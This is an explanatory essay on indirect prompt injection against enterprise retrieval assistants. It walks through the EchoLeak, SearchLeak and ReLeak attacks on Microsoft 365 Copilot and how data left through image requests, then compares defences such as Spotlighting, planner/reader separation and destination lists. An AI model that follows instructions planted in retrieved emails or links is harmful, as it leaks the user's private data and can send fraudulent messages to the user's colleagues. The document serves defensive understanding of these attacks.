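The inventors proposed using separate processes to fetch documents, extract their text, and write the index. The process that extracts text has no access to users' files, so an attacker who takes it over can't open them directly. However, the indexer's requests for documents pass through that process, and the attacker could replace a request for the canteen menu with one for Pay 2026. The fetching process therefore checks with the indexer which document it requested. The patent application shows that Microsoft's engineers understood the danger, but not that any product worked this way.

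RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, gives crawler makers a similar but narrower warning to treat the robots.txt file itself as untrusted and to limit how much of it they process.

Both warnings are about software errors, which programmers can correct. Once those errors were fixed, the words in a hostile file were harmless to a keyword engine, which only counted them.

### How does text become a command?

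A RAG system combines the user's question and the retrieved passages into one text for the model. Microsoft (2025) explains that models learn in training to follow instructions in ordinary language, so they can mistake a sentence in a passage for a request from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It requires no special file format, and a file's author can hide the instructions from human readers, for example as white text on a white background.

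Suppose Priya asks the assistant which questions about pay she still has to answer. The search returns chunks of Pay 2026 and an email from a stranger posing as a supplier, containing an instruction to pass on any salaries. If the model follows it, every permission check still passes, because Priya may read both Pay 2026 and her own email, and the answer appears on her own screen. But if the answer contains an image stored on the stranger's server, her browser will contact that server to load it, and the image's address can contain the salaries. The stranger never signed in, so no ACL applied to them.

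An assistant that can take actions as well as answer questions could do other damage. Microsoft's examples include sending fraudulent links to the user's colleagues, who would see a genuine message from someone they know.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which researchers at the security company Aim reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim published it on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how one email from any address could make Copilot send out any text in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any emails, files or chats that Copilot had retrieved. The victim didn't have to open the email, only to ask Copilot a question that led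 it to retrieve the email. The researchers showed that one email could match questions on many subjects.

Four of Copilot's safeguards failed. The classifier that looks for injected instructions missed them because they read like a message to a person. The program that removes outside links overlooked some ways of writing a link. Copilot's web page allowed images only from listed sites, but one was a Microsoft service that would forward a request to any address. Copilot could also leave the email out of its cited sources, so the user had no sign of what had happened.

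*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls this the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. The theft was a demonstration, though, and Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen similar attacks in a dozen products. According to Ravia, the attack was new in that the user did not have to direct the chatbot to the hostile text.

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that required one click. The attacker put the instruction in a link to Copilot's own search page, so a victim who checked the link would see a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and sent out what it found in a request for an image, this time through Bing. The instruction came from the link rather than a retrieved file, but as in EchoLeak, the attacker gained the use of another person's permissions. Varonis demonstrated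 the theft of an email's subject line containing a security code. Its longer list of what an attacker could take, including meeting notes and salary information, is inferred from what Copilot can search.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rated the SearchLeak flaw critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database entry from the Spanish government agency INCIBE, lists EchoLeak's score as 9.3.

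On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks that begin with an email. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) calls them "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click anything. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the dates of the fixes.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
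|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker put the instruction | Email | Link | Email |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link | Asked Copilot a question |
| How the data left | Request for an image | Request for an image | Request for an image, link to a saved file, or program code |
| When Microsoft fixed it | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |
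| Known misuse | None | None | None |

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory also lists "No" for exploitation. Microsoft is well placed to know, since the data in both cases would have passed through its services. Customers could hardly check for themselves. Korman found that Copilot's audit log could omit the name of a file Copilot had summarised, and this gap lasted until August 2025, three months after the EchoLeak fix.

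Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the same team got past Microsoft's defences three more times within eighteen months.

### Who may add to the collection?

An ACL can limit who changes a file, but a company may have connected its assistant to sources that exist to receive text from strangers:

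| Source the assistant searches for Priya | Who may read it | Who may add text to it |
|---|---|---|
| HR folder | HR and the finance director | HR |
| Project site | All 900 employees | All 900 employees |
| Customer complaints | Customer service and HR | Anyone who fills in the web form |
| Priya's mailbox | Priya | Anyone who has her address |

Of the four sources, Priya's mailbox has the fewest readers but the most people who could add text to it. A search that covers all four is only as well protected against planted text as the mailbox is.

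Web search engines have always had this problem. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 paper introducing Google, Brin and Page noted that almost nothing controls what people put on the web. Company search mostly avoided the problem because employees had written the documents. Connecting an assistant to mailboxes and complaint forms gives up much of that advantage, because outsiders can write to both.

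*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that a safeguard which inspects only the user's question will miss it. The attacker needs no access to the model. According to Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the planted text must be close enough to the question to reach the top-k and persuasive enough to change the answer. The text need not contain a command, since a false statement that a supplier has changed its bank account could also do harm.

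Filtering by ACL doesn't help, because it removes documents the user isn't allowed to read, and the attacker wants everyone to have access to the planted one. A company could also record where each chunk came from and filter by origin. A question about pay policy would then search only documents written by HR, while a question about complaints would include the web form. For shared collections, someone could approve each new document before the system indexes it. The reviewer should read the extracted text, because the displayed page may hide part of it.

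A system can easily lose track of where text came from. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a project memo, the memo looks like internal text. A summary that the system writes from the email has the same problem, so the summary should count as untrusted if any of its sources is. This parallels the rule that only people allowed to read every source should read a summary.

An administrator can also use Klein's made-up-word test here, by emailing a test account from a personal address about an invented project and then asking the assistant about it. If the assistant describes the project, outsiders can get text into the model's input.

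### Can a model learn to ignore commands in documents?

Excluding outside text would make the assistant useless for much of Priya's work, so developers have tried to make the model treat such text only as information. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, marks the untrusted text by putting symbols before and after it, inserting a special character between all its words, or converting it into a code that the model can read. The system then tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft also uses a classifier, Prompt Shields, to detect injected instructions before they reach the model.

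Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic because they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Warnings compete with the injected instruction for the model's attention, according to *MINE* (2026), and trained filters do worse on styles of attack that were not in their training data. EchoLeak got past a classifier. An attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through, as with ARBITER, which used a language model to decide who may read what, whereas a permission check gives the same answer however the attacker words the request.

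Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested an agent that held a confidential value and read web pages under an attacker's control. The basic attacks never worked, even when the agent had no instruction to keep the value secret. Attacks that framed the request differently often did:

| Defence | Reframed attacks that leaked the value |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality rule | 38.1% |
| Ordinary confidentiality rule | 31.9% |
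| Rule against revealing the value "in any form" | 0% |
| The same rule without those words | 48.8% |
| Fixed list of places the agent may send data | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

The ordinary rule made little difference, and the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap. The broad rule worked, but removing one phrase made it do worse than having no rule, so a company could not safely rely on a rule this sensitive to its exact wording.

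The last row is closer to the design in Microsoft's 2005 patent application. A planner sees the user's request and can use tools such as email, but doesn't read untrusted text. A separate reader handles that text without tools, so an instruction hidden in it has no tools to use. In Fortune (2025), Aim co-founder Gruss wanted a clearer separation because agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'".

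The separation restricts what an assistant can do. If Priya says, "Do what Reyes asks in this email", the email has to influence the plan. The reader can still return a false summary. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends a related method, information flow control, which labels data by origin and enforces rules about what untrusted data may influence. The document lists complexity, delay and wrongly blocked actions among the drawbacks of layered defences.

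### Does blocking links and images keep data in?

A system can stop data from leaving even when the model makes mistakes. Microsoft prefers defences of this kind, which it calls deterministic, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. In Rahman and Kim's test, the fixed list of destinations necessarily reduced leaks to zero, because the agent could not send anything elsewhere.

Their result assumes a closed list, and Copilot's list of allowed sites was not closed. Microsoft allowed only sites it considered safe, but some of them would fetch any address they received, and both EchoLeak and SearchLeak used such a site. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had blocked data theft through images and looked for variants of the method, yet SearchLeak used an image a year later. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of the ReLeak attacks again sent data through Bing. AIAIAI.FYI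 adds that the area where Copilot runs code also failed to block outgoing traffic, although its documentation describes such a block.

An administrator of another assistant should therefore check what each permitted site does with an address it receives, as Varonis recommends. SearchLeak also showed that safeguards have to act before the browser displays any of the answer. Copilot's safeguard disabled dangerous parts of an answer only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image.

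Even with links and images blocked, data can leak in less noticeable ways. Microsoft notes that if an outsider can see whether an assistant used a certain tool, an attacker could inject an instruction that makes the assistant use the tool only when the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Seventeen such answers would be enough to reveal Reyes's salary, just as seventeen counts were enough in the ServiceNow example.

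### Giving the assistant less to lose

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. A company can rarely do that for the whole assistant, but it can for a single task. For example, the assistant can summarise customer complaints without access to the HR folder, and it can compare salaries using Pay 2026 without access to Priya's mailbox.

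The software has to set these limits before the model reads anything. If the model can widen its own search after reading a complaint, the person who wrote the complaint can include an instruction to do so.

Copilot normally works with everything its user may open, so oversharing adds to what an attacker can take. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to review access permissions for this reason. Removing the all-staff group from the pay folder would stop an attack on Sam from reaching Pay 2026, but an attack on Priya could still reach it because she is meant to have access. Microsoft also suggests using sensitivity labels and DLP policies to keep chosen files away from Copilot. These rules can fail too, as they did in early 2026 when a fault let Copilot use labelled emails.

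Microsoft asks the user to approve actions that remain risky. For example, Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to send it. This step would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the browser sent the data without the user's approval. It helps when an assistant sends messages, unless the draft hides the secret, as the meeting date of 7 May hid a project's revenue.
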